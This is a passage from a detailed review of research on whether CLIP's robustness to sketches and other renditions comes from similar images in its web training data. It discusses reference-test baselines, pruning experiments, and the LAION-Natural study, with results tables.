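Shi and colleagues then applied the plane to models that had played no part in the fit. Some came from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and had trained on all of LAION-400M. Others were the team's own CLIP models after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet or after WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot ones. The figures are effective robustness in points, for models first trained on LAION:

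| Model | ImageNet-R, one reference | ImageNet-R, two references | Average of four tests, one reference | Average of four tests, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 39.80 | 7.49 | 22.59 | 1.30 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −4.45 | 2.27 | −1.29 | 2.01 |
| WiSE-FT | 13.08 | 7.40 | 8.29 | 4.68 |

For OpenCLIP, more than four fifths of the apparent robustness on ImageNet-R disappears, but 7.49 points remain. The remainder could be a real advantage or an error of extrapolation, because OpenCLIP trained on about 27 times as much data as the largest LAION models used to fit the plane, and the effect of a slight error in the plane's tilt grows with distance. No such advantage remains on ImageNet-Sketch, where OpenCLIP's apparent robustness falls from 38.92 points to −1.31.

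OpenCLIP's training data probably included the LAION reference test, because the test images came from LAION-400M and were removed only from the 15-million sample. If so, OpenCLIP's LAION accuracy is too high, and the plane predicts too high an accuracy for it on ImageNet-R. Unlike the previous complication, this would make 7.49 points an underestimate.

WiSE-FT has the larger average residue. Some of it may not come from averaging weights, since ordinary fine-tuning also leaves the LAION models 7.50 points above the plane on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10.21 for WiSE-FT. On ImageNet-R, though, WiSE-FT is about 5 points further above the plane than ordinary fine-tuning. SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with SimCLR's image-only training, had the highest average (3.19 points) among models trained on YFCC.

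Shi and colleagues decline to call either method more robust. SimCLR adds altered images to the training data, and it is unclear what the "training distribution" of an averaged network is, so they can't be sure that the two reference tests are the right ones. Their caution is fair, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to use reference tests to identify a technique that improves robustness if the technique also changes what counts as training data.

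### What an effective robustness of zero means here

From these results, Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard image classifiers. This is roughly true under their definition. But CLIP's advantage on renditions is still real, because LAION models classify more of ImageNet-R correctly than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. That makes them the better choice for sorting a collection of cartoons.

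The difficulty with the second reference test is that it probably contains many renditions. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that renditions make up between 7.9% and 13.9% of LAION-200M, the version of LAION without near-duplicates, but only between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. Shi and colleagues don't report what their test is made of, but they drew it from LAION and describe no filter for style. At LAION-200M's rates, it would contain roughly 1,600 to 2,800 renditions. Models with equal scores on such a test are partly matched on how well they classify renditions, so it would not be surprising if they also did equally well on ImageNet-R.

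That can't be the whole explanation, however. Suppose a tenth of the LAION test consists of renditions, and a LAION model is 40 percentage points more accurate on them than an ImageNet model. This raises its overall LAION accuracy by only 4 points. LAION accuracy probably predicts ImageNet-R so well because it partly reflects which dataset a model was trained on. Among models with the same ImageNet accuracy, those with higher LAION accuracy tend to have been trained on more LAION data.

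The method shows that the advantage comes with the training data, but not how the data produces it. If LAION contained no drawings, but its variety taught models to recognise objects in styles they had never seen, accuracy on ImageNet-R would still rise with the share of LAION in the training data. Accuracy on LAION would rise too, the plane would fit, and effective robustness would again be close to zero. The method would therefore give the same result for a model that generalises as for one that has seen thousands of cartoons.

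The pattern across tests favours the explanation that models learned from cartoons in LAION. If LAION mainly taught models something general about objects, ImageNet accuracy should predict accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as poorly as it does on ImageNet-R, but it predicts ObjectNet accuracy fairly well ($R^2 = 0.849$). This evidence is only circumstantial, because ObjectNet and ImageNet-R also differ in other ways.

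Read this way, the 2023 result is much closer to that of Fang and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues said that CLIP gets its effective robustness from its training images. Shi and colleagues adjust for the training data and find almost no effective robustness left. The two groups disagree about whether an advantage that comes from the data should count as robustness.

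### Limits and later use

Shi and colleagues list several limits of their method. The most serious in practice is that it requires knowing what every model trained on, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose 51-point lead over ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R had started the argument. They focus on two training sets at a time, and adding a third would mean training many more models to get a good fit. The method also assumes that accuracy on the shifted set follows a line within each group, so they left out ImageNet-A.

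They also assume that the two reference tests are closer to each other than to the shifted test, and give ImageNet-Sketch as an example of a test far from ImageNet, YFCC and LAION. If around a tenth of LAION is renditions, this assumption is weakest for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where the second reference makes the most difference. They acknowledge that these tests may be less out-of-distribution for web-trained models than for standard classifiers, and that the training data may overlap with the tests.

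The plane is also not meant for ranking models that share a training set. Shi and colleagues compared the rankings from one reference with those from two using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Among the LAION models, with LAION as the single reference, $\tau$ was 0.65 on ImageNet-R but −0.49 on ImageNet-V2. These models differ very little in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so much of the reordering there may be noise. Shi and colleagues recommend using both measures.

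*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also supports the worry about baselines. It reports no readily apparent linear trend on the logit scale across models trained on a wide range of datasets, and stresses the importance of choosing a good baseline.

The most direct criticism is about cost. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, object that several reference tests mean several evaluation runs, and propose to keep ImageNet as the only reference but measure something other than accuracy. They look at how bad a model's mistakes are. In WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's classes, a cat and a dog have a close common ancestor, while a cat and a car have only a distant one. If the true class is $c$ and the model answers $c'$, the severity of the mistake is

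$$D(c',c) = f(c) - f\big(\text{LCA}(c,c')\big)$$

where $\text{LCA}(c,c')$ is the lowest category that contains both classes and $f$ is larger for more specific categories. The score is the average of $D$ over the images that the model gets wrong.

Across 75 models, 36 trained on class labels and 39 with language, accuracy on ImageNet-R was barely correlated with ImageNet accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.020) but strongly correlated with the severity of mistakes on ImageNet ($R^2$ = 0.779). For example, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder has lower ImageNet accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50 (57.9% against 73.3%), but its mistakes are less severe (6.33 against 6.54) and its ImageNet-R accuracy is higher (56.2% against 36.1%). For ImageNet-V2, ImageNet accuracy is a much better predictor ($R^2$ = 0.962) than severity ($R^2$ = 0.339).

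Unlike the plane, this approach works for models with secret training data. *LCA-on-the-Line* argues that models with milder mistakes rely more on features that carry over to new images, such as an ostrich's long neck, and less on the grass around it. That explanation may be right, but the correlation has the same weakness as the plane. Models trained on web captions differ from ImageNet models both in their mistakes and in how many drawings they have seen, so the severity of mistakes could also partly reflect the training data.

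Some later studies keep a single reference based on ImageNet. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs grouped by what makes them unusual, such as pose or texture. At equal accuracy on the full set of ImageNet photographs, they find CLIP more robust on six of ten factors but less robust on pose and partly visible objects. A mismatch with the reference test could inflate the six advantages, though it evidently doesn't make CLIP look better on everything. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses a 100-class version of ImageNet as its only reference and defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy. That ratio can rank models differently from the usual subtraction when their reference accuracies differ.

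## 2023: near-copies of test images explain only a small part

A second reference test linked CLIP's lead on renditions to its training data, but did not show which training images were responsible. To test this more directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2023 deleted the LAION images that most resembled the test images and trained CLIP again on the rest. The retrained model did a few points worse on sketches and other renditions, but was still far ahead of ImageNet models.

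### Nearest-neighbour similarity

To measure how alike two pictures are, they pass both through the image encoder of an existing CLIP model, ViT-B/16+, and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The *nearest-neighbour similarity* of a test image $t$ to a training set $D$ is the highest value that any training image reaches:

$$s(t, D) = \max_{x \in D}\, \cos(v_t, v_x)$$

Here $v_t$ and $v_x$ are the vectors of the test image and the training image. If the training set contains a copy of the test image, the value is close to 1.

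A test image's similarity to the closest LAION image predicts accuracy well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted test images into bins by this similarity and measured the accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP model in each bin. The model got 35% of the sketches right when the closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy. They found similar correlations on the other ImageNet tests and on two unrelated datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of birds.

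The correlation doesn't show that similar training images cause the higher accuracy. A plain, conventional drawing of a cat is easy to recognise, and the web also has many drawings like it. A confusing sketch might get an odd vector from any CLIP model, which would put it far from all the training images and also make it hard to classify.

Retraining avoids this problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with LAION-200M, a dataset they made with a method called SemDeDup. SemDeDup groups images into clusters by their vectors and removes those that are too similar to one another, as *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) explains. The team deleted 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M, either at random or starting with those most or least similar to a test set. They then trained a new CLIP model on the remaining images.

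Deleting the training images most similar to test images lowered accuracy much faster than deleting images at random. Deleting those nearest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy more on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while deleting those nearest to ImageNet's validation photographs lowered it more on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

Deleting the most similar images from LAION raised accuracy in several cases on two tests of digit recognition, and deleting the least similar images lowered it. This suggests that the most similar images aren't just the best ones in LAION, with clear subjects and accurate captions, because deleting those should lower accuracy on any task.

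### A core set of 100 million images

Deleting the 100 million images least similar to the test sets hardly affected accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used this finding to build a "core set" of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M, by keeping those closest to any of six test sets (ImageNet's validation set and the five usual shifted ones). A CLIP model trained on the core set averages 50.7% on the six tests, the same as one trained on LAION-200M and 0.4 points below one trained on LAION-400M. A model trained on a set of the same size made by SemDeDup, which doesn't use the test images, averages 43.7%.

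The test images determined which training images went into the core set, so the scores of a model trained on it aren't a fair estimate of how that model would do on a new test. *DataComp* (2023), a competition in choosing training data for CLIP models, forbids any selection that depends on the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues offer the core set only for research into what drives generalisation.

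### Counting the copies

They also counted how many test images have a near-copy in each training set, meaning a training image within a distance of 0.05 in the CLIP model's vector space:

| Test set | Test images | With a near-copy in LAION-400M | With a near-copy in ImageNet's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,553 (3.1%) | 18 (0.04%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 297 (1.0%) | 104 (0.3%) |
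| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 70 (0.1%) | 1,336 (2.7%) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 24 (0.2%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 5 (0.07%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

LAION has far more copies of the sketches than ImageNet's training set does, but far fewer copies of ImageNet's validation photographs. Neither number is large. If copying raised accuracy from 35% to 69% on 3.1% of the sketches, it would add about one point to the overall ImageNet-Sketch score. On ImageNet-R, copies could add at most one point, even if CLIP would have misclassified every copied image without them.

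These counts may be too low. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that OpenAI's researchers first searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images using the model's own vector space. This gave some kinds of near-duplicates low similarity, so they trained a separate detector. Copied drawings may be especially hard to detect. The duplicate search for *FineVision* (2025), a dataset for training vision-language models, used a similarity threshold of 0.95 and missed copied hand drawings that scored just below it.

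*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) counts duplicates without using CLIP. It uses perceptual hashing, which reduces each picture to a short code that tends to survive cropping, blurring and changes of colour. It found duplicates in LAION-400M for 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.80% of ImageNet-R. Some of these matches are false, because the method is prone to errors on plain backgrounds, which are common in sketches. Even with these higher counts, removing all the matched images from the tests barely changed the accuracy of a large CLIP model, which went from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch.

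### The similarity gap and the pruning rule

LAION could also help by having pictures that aren't copies of the test images but are closer to them than anything in ImageNet's training set. LAION-200M has a closer match for 97% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and 87% in ImageNet-R, compared with 62% in ObjectNet and 15% in ImageNet's validation set.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted to know how well CLIP would do without this advantage. They call the full list of nearest-neighbour similarities, one for each test image, the *similarity gap* between a training set and a test set. Their pruning rule gives LAION the same similarity gap as ImageNet while deleting as little as possible:

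1. For a test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and note its similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Do the same for every other image in the test set.

Suppose the test image is a pencil drawing of a lighthouse, and the closest picture in ImageNet is a photograph of a lighthouse, with a similarity of 0.60 to the test image. LAION has another drawing of a lighthouse, with a similarity of 0.85, and a drawing of a castle, with a similarity of 0.55. The rule deletes the lighthouse drawing because 0.85 is more than 0.60, and keeps the castle drawing. It may still delete the castle drawing if that drawing is too similar to another test image, such as a drawing of a castle.

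After the deletion, the closest remaining LAION image might have a similarity of only 0.55, putting CLIP at a disadvantage to an ImageNet model. To make the two gaps equal, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, with captions of the form "a photo of a lighthouse". The closest training image then has the same similarity, 0.60, for both models.

### What happened to accuracy

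They trained a CLIP model from scratch on each version of the data, using a fairly small vision transformer, ViT-B/32. All accuracies are in per cent:

| Training data | Images deleted | ImageNet | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | – | 62.12 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 21.68 | 54.16 | 44.80 |
| LAION-200M + ImageNet | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 59.70 | 43.99 |
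| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 59.52 | 44.12 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 59.60 | 45.08 |
| Pruned against ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.62 | 49.58 | 72.74 | 23.47 | 59.47 | 45.08 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 68.85 | 50.25 | 72.44 | 22.99 | 60.05 | 44.43 |
| Pruned against ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 68.79 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 23.19 | 59.84 | 45.33 |
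| Pruned against ObjectNet | 266,025 | 68.75 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 22.70 | 59.37 | 43.73 |
| Pruned against all six | 12,352,759 | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 58.61 | 44.39 |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch deletes about 4% of the data and lowers accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. Pruning against ImageNet-R deletes about 3% and lowers accuracy on that test by 3.4 points. Pruning against the other four tests deletes far fewer images and hardly changes accuracy. ObjectNet accuracy varies by more than a point among those runs with no obvious pattern. Differences of about a point are therefore probably noise, but the losses on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are too large to explain that way.

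ImageNet-R accuracy falls by about the same amount whether the pruning targets ImageNet-R (3.4 points) or ImageNet-Sketch (3.6 points). This is partly because up to a third of ImageNet-R comes from ImageNet-Sketch, and because the sketch pruning deletes more images. Still, the similar drops suggest that the deleted images were useful as examples of a style, not only as close matches to particular test images.

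The losses are small compared with CLIP's lead over models trained only on ImageNet. According to the baseline fit, such a model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the sketch-pruned CLIP (68.34%) should get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The sketch-pruned CLIP gets 44.78%, about 31 points more. Before pruning, the lead was about 36 points, so the deleted images account for roughly a seventh of it.

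Shi and colleagues' objection to ImageNet as a reference test also applies less to this comparison. These CLIP models were trained on ImageNet's photographs, although those make up under 1% of their data. Adding the photographs raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but by only 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.3 on ImageNet-R.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet and got a similar result. In this version, pruning against ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy on that dataset from 72.63% to 68.28%. An ordinary ResNet-101 gets 39.81% on ImageNet-R, even though its ImageNet accuracy is 15 points higher than that of the CLIP model trained on the pruned data.

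### Scale and diversity

They infer from these results that CLIP does well mainly because its large, diverse dataset lets it learn features that generalise. The experiment rules out at least the simple form of the near-copy explanation, but it doesn't test this one. They didn't vary scale or diversity separately, and leave the role of diversity and density to future work.

Scale is a less convincing explanation than variety, because earlier experiments with subsets of a dataset had found that more data of the same kind moves a model along its line, not above it. A larger web dataset may well contain more kinds of images, but then the variety raises effective robustness, not the size. The pruned data still had both varied photographs and varied drawings, so the experiment also can't separate their effects.

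### What the pruning left behind

The rule equalises only the closest match for each test image and does not limit how many other training images can be almost as close. In the lighthouse example, LAION could keep thousands of pictures with similarities between 0.55 and 0.60, while ImageNet might have three.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted these near misses. They took each training image's highest similarity to any test image and divided it by the limit for that test image, so the rule deletes an image at 1. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images above 0.9 on this scale, and ImageNet had 131,000. For ImageNet-R, the counts were 7.4 million and 121,000. They describe the ratio of LAION's count to ImageNet's as 5 to 20, but their counts make it more than 60 on both of these tests.

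More images remained just below the similarity limit for ImageNet-Sketch than the rule had deleted. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this large and varied group to strongly influence CLIP's accuracy. If so, similar images could still explain that accuracy, provided the effect comes from many fairly similar images rather than a few very close ones.

The limit is also loose where ImageNet contains drawings. ImageNet's triceratops class, for example, has many renditions, so the closest picture there to a triceratops sketch may be another drawing. The rule then keeps every LAION drawing that is no closer to the sketch than that one.

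The rule deletes a LAION sketch of a dog if it is too close to a test sketch of a dog, but it generally leaves in sketches of animals outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLIP could learn from these how line drawings relate to photographs, and combine this with what it has learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility, called *compositional generalisation*, but don't settle it. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) later found that CLIP does have this ability, but only weakly. It was still less accurate than a model trained on the tested classes in the tested style.

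### A CLIP model as the judge of similarity

The other weakness is that the experiment uses a CLIP model to measure how similar images are. If the model's vectors don't capture some kinds of resemblance, the rule leaves some similar images in the training data, and the experiment underestimates how much similar images help. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee they removed every highly similar image.

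They checked the measure by recomputing ImageNet's nearest-neighbour similarities with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The new values correlated with the originals at 0.87 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.90 on ImageNet-R. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network, but both are CLIP models and may share blind spots. A stronger check would use a differently trained network or human judgements. They compared the scores with their own judgements only informally, by looking at pairs of images, and found that the scores agreed well with how alike the images seemed. They also cite earlier work that found good agreement with human perception.

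Nearest-neighbour similarity also predicts accuracy less well after fine-tuning. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP-based models that were fine-tuned on some image styles and tested on another. Similarity to the closest LAION image only somewhat predicted accuracy. The cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text vector of its correct class, measured before fine-tuning, was a much better predictor. Accuracy was close to zero when this similarity was low and almost perfect when it was high.

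Teterwak and colleagues conclude that similar images in the training data aren't enough, and that the model must also have learned them well. This is plausible, because CLIP learns little about an object's name from a similar image with a useless caption. But their better predictor is nearly the same quantity CLIP uses to choose its answer, so its success is not surprising. It measures how well CLIP has already learned an image, but doesn't show which training images were responsible.

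Removing every sketch from LAION would avoid most of these problems, because no similarity limit would be needed. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues thought this impractical because it would take a nearly perfect classifier of styles, and they weren't sure where to draw the boundary, for example with tattoos or a small sketch printed on an object in a photograph. Based on their later estimate of how common renditions are, at least 3 million were still in the data after the heaviest pruning.

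## 2024 and 2025: removing a whole style from the training data

In 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* separated natural images from renditions with an imperfect style classifier, although removing every drawing from LAION had seemed to need a nearly perfect one the year before. Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded every image the classifier couldn't label confidently, which left one large training set of natural images and another of renditions. A CLIP model trained only on the natural images did as well as usual on photographs, but it classified fewer than half as many renditions correctly as a model trained on the same number of ordinary web images.

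### A labelling rule based on texture

Under the sorting rule, an image counts as natural if it keeps the object's fine texture and as a rendition if the texture is flat or simplified. A grainy old photograph of a fox is natural as long as the fur still looks like fur, but it is a rendition if heavy editing has turned the fur into a patch of flat colour. A third label, "ambiguous", is for images with elements of both or of neither, such as tattoos on a clearly visible hand, sculptures surrounded by real objects, and pictures that are mostly text.

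This is narrower than ImageNet-R's definition of a rendition. A photo of a plush dog, for example, has plenty of fine texture, so it may well count as natural or ambiguous under the new rule.

One annotator labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M, at 750 to 1,000 an hour, and then went through them again. The team also labelled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets. Six of the test sets were ImageNet's validation set and the five usual shifted sets. The other six came from DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles: photographs, paintings, clipart, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority vote matched the original label on 93% of them. All the annotators were members of the team, so the agreement doesn't show that outsiders would label the images the same way.

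### Sorting 200 million images

A classifier's *precision* for a label is how often it is right when it assigns that label. Its *recall* is the share of images belonging to that label that it finds. Requiring more confidence before assigning a label usually raises precision and lowers recall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cared more about clean training sets than large ones, so they set each candidate's confidence threshold to reach 98% precision on 3,000 labelled validation images. They then picked the candidate with the highest recall for each label.

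The best classifier for natural images was a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned to choose among the three labels. At the strict threshold, it found 41% of the natural validation images. The best one for renditions found 35% of them using *density ratios*, a method that trains a network to tell renditions from all other images. If the two groups are the same size and the network gives an image a probability $p$ of being a rendition, then $p/(1-p)$ estimates how many times more common such an image is among renditions than among other images. The classifier labels the image a rendition if this ratio is high enough.

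Running the two classifiers on LAION-200M produced *LAION-Natural*, with about 57 million images, and *LAION-Rendition*, with about 16 million. The other 64% of the images went into neither set. At 98% precision, LAION-Natural could contain around a million images that aren't natural. Any renditions among them would help the model recognize drawings, making the effect of removing renditions look smaller than it is.

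The hand labels also suggest that renditions are more common in LAION-200M than the classifiers' estimates of 7.9% (strict thresholds) and 13.9% (default thresholds). The annotator labelled about 26% of the 19,000 random images as renditions. When the classifiers disagree about an image, it is counted as ambiguous rather than as a rendition.

### Cleaning the test sets

A model trained only on photographs can score points on a rendition test if some of the test images are photographs. Of the 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. With default thresholds, the classifiers label 9.75% of ImageNet-R as natural, which looks too high given the hand count. Some DomainNet sets are more mixed, with natural images making up about 10% of the sampled paintings and renditions making up 11% of the sampled "real" photographs.

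Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore made cleaned versions of the tests, keeping only the images that pass the strict thresholds. The cleaned ImageNet-R has 15,847 of the original 30,000 images and still covers all 200 classes. The cleaned ImageNet-Sketch has 34,564 of 50,889 images and covers 991 of the 1,000 classes.

### The same number of images, with and without renditions

They then trained small CLIP models (ViT-B/32) from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. One was LAION-Natural, and another was a random subset of LAION-200M. For the other two, they replaced 13 or 16 million of LAION-Natural's images with images from LAION-Rendition. The table gives average accuracies, in per cent, over five natural tests and seven rendition tests:

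| Training data | Natural, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random subset of LAION-200M | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |

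On the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained on LAION-Natural scores 21.8 percentage points lower than the one trained on the random subset. On the cleaned photograph tests it scores 2.7 points higher, probably because the same classifier chose the natural images for both training and testing, so the two sets are likely to resemble each other. On the original photograph tests, before cleaning, it scores 0.7 points lower.

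To see whether the loss depends on scale, the team repeated the comparison with 16, 30 and 45 million images. For each size $n$ they divided one accuracy by the other:

$$r(n) = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on } n \text{ images from LAION-Natural}}{\text{accuracy after training on } n \text{ random images from LAION-200M}}$$

On the cleaned tests, $r$ was around 1 or slightly higher for photographs and around 0.4 for most of the rendition sets, and it hardly changed with $n$. A constant ratio means the gap in percentage points grows as the models improve. For example, if a model trained on random images goes from 30% to 40% on drawings, the one trained on photographs goes from 12% to 16%, and the gap grows from 18 points to 24.

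Effective robustness shows the same pattern. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured it against a baseline of ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they found that models trained on LAION-Natural are as robust as those trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural models are much closer to the ImageNet models. ImageNet also contains a few renditions, so the team trained ResNets on about a million ImageNet images that their classifier labelled natural. This made no significant difference, so those few renditions don't seem to matter.

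In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but didn't identify which ones were responsible. These results show that, for renditions, much of the gain comes from other renditions in the training data, which is a form of *domain contamination*. A huge and varied collection of photographs is no substitute for them. But CLIP keeps its advantage on ObjectNet after the renditions are removed, so this kind of contamination doesn't explain that advantage. The advantage must come from the web's photographs, either because they are varied or because some of them resemble ObjectNet's.

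### How many renditions a model needs

The two mixtures show that a model can learn about renditions with little loss on natural images. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowers the score on the cleaned natural tests by 0.75 points and raises the score on the cleaned rendition tests by 23 points. Replacing three million more lowers the natural score by another 0.4 points and raises the rendition score by only 1.3.

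Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions for several sizes of training set. They plotted accuracy on photographs ($a$) against accuracy on renditions ($b$) and called the mixture furthest from the origin the best, which is the one with the largest $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. With the cleaned accuracies in the table, LAION-Natural scores 43.5, the mixture with 13 million renditions scores 56.4, and the mixture with 16 million scores 57.1.

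The best results came from a ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, whatever the size of the training set. This range depends on giving the two averages equal weight, which suits a benchmark but not necessarily an application. Someone who only wants to classify photographs would use fewer renditions, though probably not zero, because adding some to a fixed set of photographs slightly raised accuracy on photographs too.

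In another experiment, the team kept the number of photographs fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests, so models do learn something from photographs that helps them classify drawings. However, adding a small number of renditions improved that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

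### What the 2023 pruning had left in the data

The new classifiers also explain why CLIP lost only a few points in 2023, when the same group deleted the LAION images closest to the test images. Many renditions remained in the training data. Even with the strict thresholds, the classifiers label 6.4% of the most heavily pruned dataset as renditions. That is about 12 million images, roughly three quarters of the number they find in LAION-200M with the same thresholds. With the default thresholds, the share is 11.8%, or about 22 million images.

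Since 13 million renditions in a set of 57 million images are enough to match ordinary web data, it isn't surprising that a model trained on at least 12 million renditions could still recognise sketches. Renditions make up a smaller share of the larger dataset, but it also has more photographs, and models trained on more photographs need fewer renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that their result directly challenges their earlier paper. It challenges the paper's interpretation more than its measurements. Near-copies of test images still explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions. But the earlier paper had inferred that a large, diverse dataset leads CLIP to learn features that generalise, even though its pruned dataset still contained images in the style being tested.

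### Objections to the comparison

One weakness is that the strict filter used for LAION-Natural removes ambiguous images as well as renditions. Ambiguous images make up between 25% and 64% of the random subset, depending on the thresholds. Some combine a photograph with a drawing, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such images to be especially useful for learning how the two relate. Part of the 21.8-point gap could therefore come from removing ambiguous images.

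The mixtures avoid this problem because they and LAION-Natural both exclude the images that the filter set aside as ambiguous. Swapping in 13 million clear renditions was enough to match the random subset's score. If the hand count of 26% is right, the random subset has about 15 million renditions, which would explain its score without any special contribution from ambiguous images.

Differences in which objects the sets contain are harder to rule out, but they are unlikely to explain a gain of 23 points. The team didn't control which classes appear in each set and expects them to differ. If LAION-Rendition has more lighthouses than LAION-Natural, a model trained on a mixture of the two could do better on lighthouse drawings just because it was trained on more lighthouses. But it should then also do better on photographs of lighthouses, and on average the models trained on mixtures did slightly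 worse on photographs.

It is also uncertain whether the result holds for much larger models. The experiments used one small architecture, and the training sets differed in size by a factor of only 3.5. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, seven times as many as in LAION-Natural. The stable ratio is some evidence that scale won't help, as are earlier findings that more data of the same kind moves a model along its line. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the extension to larger datasets a conjecture.

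A CLIP model that has seen almost no drawings still recognises a fair number of them. Its score of 17.8% is much better than chance, which is at most 0.5% on these tests. The claim in the paper's abstract that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" goes too far. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say more cautiously on their project page that renditions in the training set significantly influence CLIP's performance on such tests.

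### Drawings of some classes but not others

LAION-Natural excludes the style entirely, whereas a typical web dataset is more likely to contain drawings of many things but few or none of a particular object. A model could still recognise drawings of that object through compositional generalisation, a possibility the 2023 study had raised but not settled.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs, mainly from ImageNet-Captions, and on images from DomainNet's other styles. They used templates to caption the DomainNet images, producing captions such as "a sketch of a dog" or "an image of a dog". For each style they held out the same 15 classes, including lions, pizzas and traffic lights, and tested the models on images of those classes in that style. The models had to choose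 from all 345 DomainNet class names.

Sketches illustrate the design. One model saw only photographs. Another also saw the four other non-photographic styles, but no sketches. A third saw photographs and sketches of the other 330 classes, and a fourth saw those sketches as well as the four other styles. To find out how well a model could do with matched training, Kempf and colleagues also gave the fourth model sketches of the 15 test classes. They kept the training sets about the same size, so adding one style meant using fewer images of the others. The table gives accuracies on the 15 classes, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

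| Training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, the four other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
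| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

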